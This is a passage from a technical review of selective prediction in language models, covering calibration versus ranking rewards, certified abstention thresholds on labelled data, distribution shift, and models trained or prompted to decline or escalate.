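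### Training a model to rank its answers

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for ranking in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, where they call calibration "neither sufficient nor necessary" for deciding which answers to release. They accept that a threshold on perfectly calibrated scores limits the released error rate. But such scores can still mix right and wrong answers, so that every threshold releases errors, withholds correct answers, or both. At 60% coverage, Score C releases 30 errors and withholds 230 correct answers. Calibration is unnecessary because miscalibrated scores, like the 0.4 and 0.3 above, can still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Luo and colleagues conclude that developers who want a good gate should train directly for ranking.

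Their method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), builds the reward out of the AURC. An error at the top of the ranking counts in every released set, from the smallest to the largest, while an error at the bottom counts only when the gate releases everything. Collecting these contributions gives each answer a weight that depends on its rank $r$, where $r = 1$ is the least confident of $N$ answers:

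$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{N-j+1}.$$

For five answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. The AURC equals the sum of the weights of the wrong answers, divided by $N$. If it were used directly as a reward, it would penalise errors but give correct answers nothing, so a confident correct answer would get the same reward as a lucky guess. RLSR therefore gives a reward of $+\alpha_r$ for a correct answer and $-\alpha_r$ for a wrong one.

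An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $\alpha_r(2p-1)$. The weights always add up to $N$, so the total expected reward for a batch is highest when the largest weights go to the answers most likely to be correct. Stated confidence affects the reward only through its rank, so a model that halved all its confidence values would earn the same reward.

Ranking needs a pool of answers to compare. Luo and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 48 questions and ranked all 1,536 together. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the multi-paragraph questions that Damani and colleagues had used for RLCR, the calibration reward, and compared RLSR with RLCR and with training for correctness alone. These are the averages on two test sets of the same kind, using stated confidence as the score:

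| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy, most confident 10% | Accuracy, most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLCR had by far the best calibration and RLSR the best ranking. To rule out accuracy differences as the explanation, Luo and colleagues looked only at questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. The model trained for correctness had an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong. With RLCR the averages were 0.45 and 0.39, and with RLSR they were 0.89 and 0.52.

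RLSR also had a lower AURC than RLCR on six unfamiliar datasets (0.41 against 0.46). Its advantage was smaller after training on mathematics (0.24 against 0.26 on similar questions), and RLCR did better on one mathematics test, MATH-500. The advantage was also smaller with a Llama model (0.41 against 0.43 on the multi-paragraph questions). When Luo and colleagues repeated the main test five times with some randomness in the answers, RLSR averaged 0.478 and RLCR 0.509, a clear difference but less than half the one in the table. Reducing the pool from 48 questions to 32 raised RLSR's AURC on the unfamiliar datasets to 0.47, the same as with training for correctness.

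Another of their comparisons suggests that the source of the score can matter more than the reward. They took the model trained only for correctness and scored each answer by agreement among eight samples, which requires running the model eight times per question. Its AURC on the multi-paragraph questions was 0.37, well below the 0.44 of RLSR with stated confidence. Retraining RLSR with agreement as its score lowered the AURC only slightly more, to 0.35. A third of the answers in RLSR's most confident tenth were wrong when it used stated confidence, and none of the stated-confidence results would satisfy a deployer who needs few errors.

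### A simulated medical deployment

Luo and colleagues then tested the three trained models as gates on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. None of the models had trained on medicine, and they answered 57% to 59% of the questions correctly. The target was 75% accuracy among released answers. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that met the target on 1,272 validation questions, then applied it to 1,273 test questions.

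After training for correctness alone, no threshold worked. Even at a confidence of 1.0, only 66.6% of the answers were right. Temperature scaling, with a fitted temperature of about 48, compressed the scores into a range from 0.38 to 0.62 but did not change the risk-coverage curve, as the proof implies.

| Measure | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold chosen | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Coverage on validation questions | 1.7% | 3.0% |
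| Coverage on test questions | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy of released validation answers | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy of released test answers | 72.2% | 78.9% |

RLSR met the target on the test questions and RLCR missed it, but both results are based on very few answers. The gate released 38 answers with RLSR, 8 of them wrong, and 18 with RLCR, 5 of them wrong. If one of those 5 had been correct, RLCR would have been above 75%. For RLSR, a 95% confidence interval on 30 correct answers out of 38 runs from about 64% to 89%, so the gate's true accuracy could easily be below the target. With RLSR, the gate also withheld roughly 700 correct answers. The paper describes this coverage as reasonable in its conclusion but as low in its discussion, where it adds that whether the coverage is acceptable depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention.

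The low coverage is related to a limitation that Luo and colleagues state. The AURC averages over all levels of coverage, so improving it does not guarantee more coverage at any particular error rate, least of all a strict one. For our thousand questions, a score D could rank 300 correct answers highest and give the other 700, of which 200 are wrong, a single lower value. Its AURC would be 0.097, worse than score C's 0.085. But a deployer who tolerates at most 1% errors could release 300 answers with score D and none with score C. When the target error rate is known, Luo and colleagues suggest training for coverage at that rate instead, which they have not yet tried.

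### What ranking leaves open

Defenders of calibration reply that a good ranking doesn't show where to put the threshold. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two models that are each right 65% of the time. One reports 65% confidence in every answer and the other 99%. Every ranking measure rates them the same, which Woo and colleagues call "calibration blindness". Yet a threshold of 0.90 would withhold all of the first model's answers and release all of the second's, 35% of them wrong. Because neither model's scores vary, no threshold would be useful for either, but inflated scores can also mislead someone deploying a model that ranks its answers well. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, warns of a similar problem in medicine. Two models with nearly identical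 ROC curves can differ sharply in calibration, and the miscalibrated one misleads any decision that depends on the absolute risk.

Calibration's defenders can also ask for more than a low overall ECE. Score A is calibrated only on average. If we split its answers into score C's two groups, its 0.8 is 15 points too low for one and 22.5 points too high for the other. Woo and colleagues require calibration in every category of question, because opposite errors in different categories cancel out in the total. Rabanser and Papernot, from the ranking side, similarly conclude that little ranking error remains when confidence is calibrated within a rich enough collection of overlapping groups, a property called multicalibration. Calibration as the ECE measures it is therefore insufficient, but the case against this stricter version is much weaker.

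A deployer does not have to choose between correct ranking and calibration. A developer can train for ranking and then fit a strictly increasing map on graded answers, which corrects the scale without changing the order. Luo and colleagues describe a "practical tension" between the two aims because RLSR ends up with a higher ECE than RLCR, which may be true of a single training reward. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* calls the supposed trade-off between discrimination and calibration a misconception. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) combines the aims differently, by choosing which cases to release so that the confidence scores are calibrated among them, even if they are unreliable elsewhere.

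Most of the disagreement disappears once a deployer has a labelled check set. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that selection needs only ranking, and has the deployer choose the cut-off on validation data, for example to withhold 20% of cases or to leave at most 5% errors. The 5% rule releases the same 600 answers with score B as with score C. Advocates of calibration also need graded answers, to fit or check their probabilities. Calibrated scores remain more convenient when errors matter more on some questions than on others. Neither side can fix a score like A except by replacing it with one that separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

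## The case for certifying the threshold on labelled data

A gate can meet its target on the check set and still miss it in use, as the RLCR model's gate did on Luo and colleagues' medical questions. Chance alone can cause such a miss when the gate releases only about 20 answers.

Advocates of certification therefore want an upper limit on the error rate among released answers, computed from graded answers, before they trust a score's calibration or ranking. The score may be badly distorted. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the score only to rank the answers, and their guarantee comes entirely from how they choose the threshold.

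### From a check set to a certified threshold

Suppose a deployer wants at most a share $\alpha$ of the released answers to be wrong, and accepts a probability $\delta$, typically 5%, of ending up with a gate that misses this target. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the system on a labelled check set and record the score of each answer and whether it is correct.
2. List $K$ candidate thresholds without looking at which answers are correct.
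3. At each candidate, count the released answers, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
4. From $n$ and $k$, compute an upper bound $U$ on the true released error rate, using $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which $U \le \alpha$. If none passes, release nothing.

The usual bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which for a single threshold solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

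If the true error rate were $U$, a sample of $n$ released answers would contain $k$ or fewer errors with probability $\delta$. If the rate were higher than $U$, this probability would be less than $\delta$.

We divide $\delta$ by $K$ because every bound has some chance of being too low. A deployer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most convenient one is more likely to rely on a bound that is too low than one who tests a single threshold. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 keeps the probability that any of the bounds is wrong at or below $\delta$. *I-CALM* (2026), which certifies thresholds on stated confidence, draws ordinary 95% intervals around its error curve but warns against using them to choose a threshold, because they are no longer valid after someone has searched the curve for one.

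We can use the thousand graded questions from earlier as a check set for score B, with 0.95 and 0.90 as candidate thresholds. At 0.95 there are 30 errors among 600 released answers, which gives an upper bound of 7.1% on the error rate. At 0.90 there are 200 errors among 1,000, which gives 22.6%. A deployer with a 10% target can therefore use 0.95, but one with a 5% target can use neither threshold, even though the observed error rate at 0.95 is exactly 5%. Score B's overconfidence doesn't affect these bounds, because they depend only on the counts. Score A, which gives every answer the same value, can't pass at either target.

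Another way to handle several thresholds is fixed-sequence testing. The deployer orders the candidates from strict to lenient, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. A threshold that is too lenient can therefore pass only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which has probability at most $\delta$. But the strictest threshold may release too few answers to pass even if all of them are correct, and testing then ends before it reaches a useful threshold. *I-CALM* includes a version with several starting points.

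### How many labels a certificate takes

When the released answers contain no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^n = \delta$, so the number of released answers needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, this is roughly $3/\alpha$. The table gives the exact numbers, and also the numbers for one error and for a deployer who tries 20 thresholds.

| Target error rate | One preset threshold, no errors | One preset threshold, one error | 20 candidate thresholds, no errors |
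|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,989 |

Only released answers count towards these minimums, so the labelled set has to be larger. If the gate releases one answer in five, certifying 5% takes at least 295 labelled questions and certifying 1% takes at least 1,495. Planning for the minimum is also optimistic, because it leaves no room for errors. A gate with a true error rate of 2%, well below a 5% target, has only a 30% chance of making no errors in 59 released answers.

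### Conformal abstention bounds a different error rate

Some published guarantees appear to need far fewer labels, but they limit something else. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, count a loss of 1 when the system releases a wrong answer and 0 when it releases a correct one or abstains. The average loss is the probability that any given question leads to a released error:

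$$\Pr(\text{released and wrong}) = \text{coverage} \times \text{released error rate}.$$

If a gate releases 100 answers per 1,000 questions and 40 of them are wrong, it satisfies a 5% limit on this quantity, because 4% of all questions lead to a released error. But 40% of the answers it releases are wrong. A retailer who budgets for a number of mistakes per thousand enquiries might accept the 4% rate, but the 40% rate is what matters to a nurse reading a released answer about a dose.

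With $m$ labelled questions, of which $k$ lead to released errors at a given threshold, the conformal rule picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{k+1}{m+1} \le \alpha.$$

If the check set contains no released errors, 19 questions are enough for a limit of 5% and 99 for 1%. The rule needs no correction for trying several thresholds, because raising the threshold can only remove released errors, whereas it can raise or lower the released error rate. But the guarantee holds only on average over check sets, so an individual deployer's risk may exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show how to convert it into a guarantee that holds with high probability. With the simplest conversion, the risk exceeds $\alpha/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. To be 95% sure of staying below 5%, the deployer would then have to aim for an average of 0.25%, which takes 399 questions without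 a released error. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give tighter methods.

In the experiments, the confidence score was the agreement among several answers from Gemini Pro, which also judged which answers matched. The rule kept the released errors within the limit, and on a dataset with long answers it abstained less often than gates that used token probabilities. On short trivia answers, the two methods did about equally well.

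*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) offers separate guarantees on how often the model answers and how often the answers it gives are correct. The second guarantee corresponds to the error rate among released answers.

### Eleven small models with 200 labels each

Shen tested whether 200 labelled questions are enough to certify a confidence threshold. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from two tests and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA has wrong options that reflect common misconceptions. For each of the 22 pairs of a model and a test, Shen used 200 labelled questions to fit Platt scaling and certify a threshold, then checked the result on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge or 617 TruthfulQA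 questions.

The same 200 answers can serve both purposes because Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves every set of released answers unchanged. Isotonic regression merges groups according to the labels, so Shen's proof does not cover it.

Labels need checking before they are used to certify a threshold, because certification does not test them. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the first option was correct in all 817 questions. A model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%, and a certificate could have reflected nothing more than a preference for the first option. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing "A" scored 24.8%.

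At 95% confidence and a 20% error target, three of the 22 pairs received a threshold:

| Model and test | Accuracy without a gate | Coverage | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

All three stayed within the target on the test questions. The gates made little difference on the science questions. The larger model was wrong only 8.2% of the time without a gate, and its gate released almost everything. A gate brought a model from missing the target to meeting it only on TruthfulQA, where it withheld more than half of the answers. One of these was a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence. The model stated a confidence of 0.90, which Platt scaling lowered to 0.696, just under the certified threshold of 0.702.

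No pair passed at a 10% target, in large part because the samples were small. With 20 candidate thresholds, a gate that releases all 200 answers can be certified at 10% only if at most 8 are wrong. Qwen2.5-14B got about 8% of the science questions wrong, so we would expect about 16 errors in 200. Certifying that its true error rate was below 10% would have taken roughly 2,000 labelled questions.

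Sampling luck probably also explains why Gemma 3 12B received no threshold at the 20% target, even though it answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, more than Qwen2.5-7B. With 20 candidates, 200 released answers may contain at most 24 errors at this target. A model with Gemma's error rate makes about 22 on average, so a check set with only a few more errors than that would exceed the limit.

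Shen regards a refusal to return a threshold as useful information, because a procedure that always returned one would sometimes lead to an unsuitable model being deployed. That is reasonable, but a refusal can mean either that the gate is bad or that there were too few labels, and the deployer can tell which only by looking at the counts.

### A larger check set and a different score

Dong and Shinnou ran the procedure on seven open models, using semantic entropy as the score. Semantic entropy measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over different meanings, and it takes more computation than stated confidence. The gate released an answer when the entropy was low enough. They chose the threshold on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits.

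They compared the Clopper-Pearson bound with a simpler one derived from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the observed error rate:

$$U = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The simplicity is expensive. With no errors and 95% confidence, this bound needs 600 released answers to certify 5%, about ten times as many as Clopper-Pearson. On trivia questions with a 5% target, it found no threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models. Clopper-Pearson did much better, as this selection of results at the 5% target shows:

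| Model and test | Error rate without a gate | Splits with no threshold | Coverage when a threshold passed | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trivia | 8.8% | 0 of 100 | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 11.5% | 0 of 100 | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 27.1% | 0 of 100 | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trivia | 16.3% | 34 of 100 | 23.8% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna 13B, common sense | 34.7% | 86 of 100 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
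| Vicuna 7B, trivia | 16.9% | 99 of 100 | 29.9% | 5.7% |

The most encouraging result was for Llama 3.1 8B, which got more than a quarter of the common-sense questions wrong. The gate released 39.1% of its answers, and 4.1% of those were wrong. In Shen's study, the same model received no certificate at 20% on either test. The questions, the number of labels and the score all differed between the studies, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the gap.

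The experiments do not fully match the theorem. Dong and Shinnou prove the guarantee for bounds computed with $\delta/K$, but their runs used the full $\delta$. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, but their algorithm goes through every score in the check set and keeps the last threshold that passes. Fixed-sequence testing from the same starting point would have stopped immediately, since a single released answer can't certify a 5% error rate. The low error rates in most rows are good evidence that the method works in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover these runs.

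The last two rows also show a weakness in even the correct version. The theorem limits the probability that the procedure returns a threshold that is too lenient, so refusals count as successes. If the procedure refuses to certify a weak model in 95 splits out of 100 and returns too lenient a threshold in the other five, the 95% guarantee holds even though every returned threshold was too lenient. A deployer who obtains a certificate after several refusals, perhaps by drawing new check sets until one passes, should therefore have much less than 95% confidence in it.

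A certificate also depends on how accurately the answers were graded. For the trivia questions, a program marked an answer correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so the 5% limit applies to errors as that program counts them.

### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

These calculations all assume that the questions in use resemble a random sample from the same source as the check set. Shen tested what happens when they don't by choosing thresholds for a 20% error rate on the science questions and applying them to TruthfulQA. With raw scores, every model's error rate exceeded 20%.

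| Model | Coverage, raw scores | Released error rate, raw scores | Coverage, temperature-scaled | Released error rate, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none released |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

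The last two columns use a separate temperature for each test, which already requires labels from the new test. Even so, rescaling brought only Gemma 3 12B from far outside the target to nearly within it. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on about half of the TruthfulQA questions but stated high confidence in almost all of its answers, so nearly all of them passed the threshold.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then mixed its usual questions with equal numbers from other collections, such as news and trivia. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was correct about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. A single threshold therefore held back too few answers to the unfamiliar questions.

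The remedy was a second model that predicted whether an answer was correct from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. It was trained on familiar questions and on questions from a collection not used in the test. At 80% accuracy, it raised coverage from 48% to 56%, or to 54% when trained on familiar questions alone. A perfect ranking of the answers would have given 75%. The thresholds behind these figures were chosen on the test questions themselves, so the figures show that the second model ranked answers better but don't show that a threshold set in advance would hold. The second model helped when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed, as they are for most deployed assistants, but had almost no advantage when all the questions were of one kind.

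In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to certified thresholds. They used small Qwen and Phi models that choose from a fixed list of options, and trained a score to predict errors from signals such as the gap between the two most likely options. They certified a threshold on this score for 10% error at 90% confidence, using the original tasks and two unrelated datasets that stood in for future changes. Then they changed the subject matter, how often each option was correct, or the list of options, or added requests that no option fitted.

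The error rate among released answers exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. If nothing had changed, a 90% guarantee would allow about 3 such failures. With the same certification but the highest option probability as the score, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 tests. A better score can therefore keep a certified threshold usable on questions that the certificate does not formally cover. Saeed and colleagues say that no procedure can guarantee an error rate under unseen changes.

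A threshold can also become too strict on a new task. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds set on a demanding general-knowledge test released no answers from Qwen and Gemma models on the ARC science questions. Certifying a new threshold takes labels from the new task, and 25 labelled examples are too few to certify even a 10% error target, because the upper bound on the error rate is 11.3% even with no errors among them.

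The proportions of different kinds of question can change even when the individual questions are familiar. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this with requests to a virtual assistant, including some that the assistant couldn't handle. When the share of those requests rose from 6.25% in the certification data to 30%, the accuracy of the released answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the certification data to match the new mixture brought accuracy back to 93.5%, but coverage dropped to 45.5%. That reweighting used the exact new proportions. With estimated proportions, coverage was higher and accuracy lower.

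### When the model, the conversation or the facts change

A certificate applies only to the version of the system it was issued for. In Shen's data, a temperature fitted separately for each model and test gave an average ECE of 0.072. One temperature per test, shared by all models, gave 0.155, hardly better than a single temperature for everything. A deployer who replaces the model therefore can't assume that the same score still means the same thing. Updating the same model is also risky. Saeed and colleagues cite earlier work in which successive rounds of fine-tuning reduced coverage before accuracy, and they certify a new threshold for each kind of data after an update.

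Long conversations raise a similar difficulty, because the text before each answer keeps growing. In Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers, changing only the preceding text altered both the size of the scores and their order. A threshold certified on single questions may therefore not hold at the tenth turn of a conversation. The binomial formula also assumes independent answers, but a misunderstanding in the second turn can spoil all the later ones, so 59 correct answers from six conversations are weaker evidence than 59 from separate conversations.

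Finally, the right answer can change while the question and the model stay the same. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026 by the British fact-checking charity, tested leading chatbots on the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated information as current or contradicted their answers from other days. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others when asked when England last won a major football trophy.

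Graders working before the change of prime minister would have marked "Keir Starmer" as correct, and the answer would have counted as a success in a certificate based on their labels. Full Fact did not test confidence scores or gates, and its 22 questions are too few to estimate a general error rate. But its chief executive, Chris Morris, observed that the answers sounded equally confident whether they were correct or out of date, so readers could not tell from the wording which were which.

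*Available Guardrails* suggests that this kind of change is hard to manage. Reweighting can't help, because the questions look the same as before. In its tests, when the change had a severity of 5%, new labels brought the accuracy of released answers back to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recertified gate released nothing. Within 2,000 checks, monitoring detected only 11.3% of shifts with a severity of 2.5%, and by then users had already received the answers.

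## The case for letting the model decide when to decline

Every gate described so far compares a score with a threshold that someone outside the model has chosen. Some researchers instead let the model choose between answering and saying "I don't know", and shape that choice through instructions or training. The deployer then needs no separate scoring step. The decision might also be better informed, because a score reduces everything the model has computed about a question to one number.

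### Announcing the payoffs

The main proposal of *I-CALM* is a prompt with three parts: the points for each outcome, a request for a confidence score with the answer, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the standard version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The points appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

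A model with probability $p$ of being correct expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points from answering. Declining is better when

$$2p - 1 < 0.4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 0.70.$$

Subtracting 0.4 from all three payoffs shows that this is the exam penalty of Kalai and colleagues at a target of 0.70.

The researchers tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short questions, many of them about obscure facts. When a model declined, it also had to give its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been correct. For comparison, they asked the models for answers and stated confidence without the payoffs or principles, then released the most confident answers until coverage matched that of the original prompt.

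| Model | Coverage | Released error rate, threshold on stated confidence | Released error rate, payoff prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The outside threshold did better with GPT-5 mini, and the payoff prompt did better with Llama. The difference for Gemini was within the margin of error. *I-CALM* reports an average improvement of 28.7% over stated confidence, measured by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. But that figure averages changes of −8%, +16% and +78%, so most of it comes from Llama. Llama still got more than half of its released answers wrong.

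GPT-5 mini also paid little attention to the size of the payoffs. A larger reward for declining should make a model answer less often, but its coverage hardly moved:

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 58.9% | 36.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 59.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 60.5% | 37.9% |

A model that had accurate estimates of its chance of being right and followed the payoffs would have had an error rate of at most 10% in the last row. More extreme payoffs, tested without the principles, gave similar results. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points moves the break-even confidence from 0.70 to 0.994, yet the released error rate went from 41.8% to 42.5%. With a reward of 40 points for declining, no answer is worth giving, but the model still gave about two thirds of the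 answers it would have got right. Offering any reward for declining did cut coverage from about 85% to 69%, and the principles reduced it further. GPT-5 mini seems to have responded to the payoffs as general encouragement to be careful.

### Training the model to abstain

Training could teach a model to act on a stated threshold. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to answer or write "IDK" according to a confidence threshold $\tau$ given in the prompt. A correct answer earned $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention zero. These rewards are the exam-penalty scores multiplied by $1-\tau$. They trained four variants, three times each, on 504 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.

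The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The two gates in the table are the ones from the earlier trivia results, and the reward is the average per question.

| Method | TriviaQA reward | Coverage | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Best of the four trained policies | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Gate on recalibrated P(True) | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
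| Gate on trained scorer | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | none released |

The trained policies did much better than the prompt alone, but even the best of them scored lower than either gate. The results also varied a lot between training runs. The best policy beat a variant with a fixed penalty by 0.051 and 0.075 in two runs and lost to it by 0.019 in the third. Terven and colleagues consider the comparisons between variants inconclusive.

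The researchers then applied everything, without refitting, to 500 items from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google.

| Method | Natural Questions reward | Coverage | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best of the four trained policies | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Gate on recalibrated P(True) | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
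| Gate on trained scorer | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | none released |

Here every method did worse than never answering. Strict grading was partly responsible, since a review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 that the automatic grader had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting the reviewed answers raised the trained scorer's reward to −0.004, which still gives no evidence that answering was worthwhile.

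The trained policy barely responded to the threshold either. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the policy's coverage on TriviaQA fell by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a variant whose training reward ignored the stated threshold. With the trained scorer, the same change cut coverage from about 41% to 21%.

Terven and colleagues point to a difficulty in the training method that may contribute to this. The method judges each of eight sampled responses against the average of the other seven. Let $c_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $\bar c$ be the average for the other seven. If all eight responses are answers, the threshold cancels:

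$$(c_i - \tau) - (\bar c - \tau) = c_i - \bar c.$$

The threshold therefore affects training directly only when some of the eight responses are abstentions and others are answers.

This was a small test of one model that answered from memory, without the fetched documents that some systems use when training a model to abstain. The policies were trained on 504 questions and the scorer on 2,000, although each policy took about two hours to train and each scorer under 40 minutes. A larger training run might do better. The choice of reward also matters. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a version of Qwen3-14B trained with a penalty for errors scored 0.167 more per trivia question than one rewarded only for correct answers.

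### What makes a model decline

A model could also learn to decline certain topics or styles of question without using its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested for this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. The researchers took its confidence from the token probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining and advice to use it when no answer was clearly correct. Because they measured confidence before offering the option to decline, the decision to decline could not have influenced the measurement.

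GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been lower. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of declining by about 12 points. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, roughly ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or the strongest measure of what the question was about. For a confidence of $c$, the fitted rule is approximately

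$$\Pr(\text{decline}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.77 - c}{0.20}\right).$$

GPT-4o thus had a soft implicit threshold of about 77%. According to the formula, it would decline about a third of the questions on which it was 90% confident and answer about a fifth of those on which it was 50% confident.

Some unmeasured property of the questions could still have both lowered confidence and separately caused the abstentions. To rule this out, Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence signal directly. This requires access to a model's internal states, so they used Google's open Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its internal states over 25 high-confidence questions, did the same for 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference between the two averages. The model had answered all 50 correctly. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's internal states, or subtracted them, while it processed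 500 other questions.

Without the intervention, Gemma declined 28.2% of these questions. It declined 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence. The questions were the same each time, so their topic or difficulty can't explain the change.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between the answers and the option to decline, and 26% to a change in how the model acted on a given confidence. The first figure is less informative than it looks because the intervention acted on something very close to the decision itself. They had picked the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of declining, and Gemma chooses the most probable option.

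A model that acts on its confidence may also still decline the wrong questions. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. Its token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, so a simple threshold on that confidence would probably have removed far more errors at the same coverage.

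### Weighing the cost of escalation

When a person can take over, the model also has to account for the time that person would spend. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The prompt usually included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with similar credit scores had been approved. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time.

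| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

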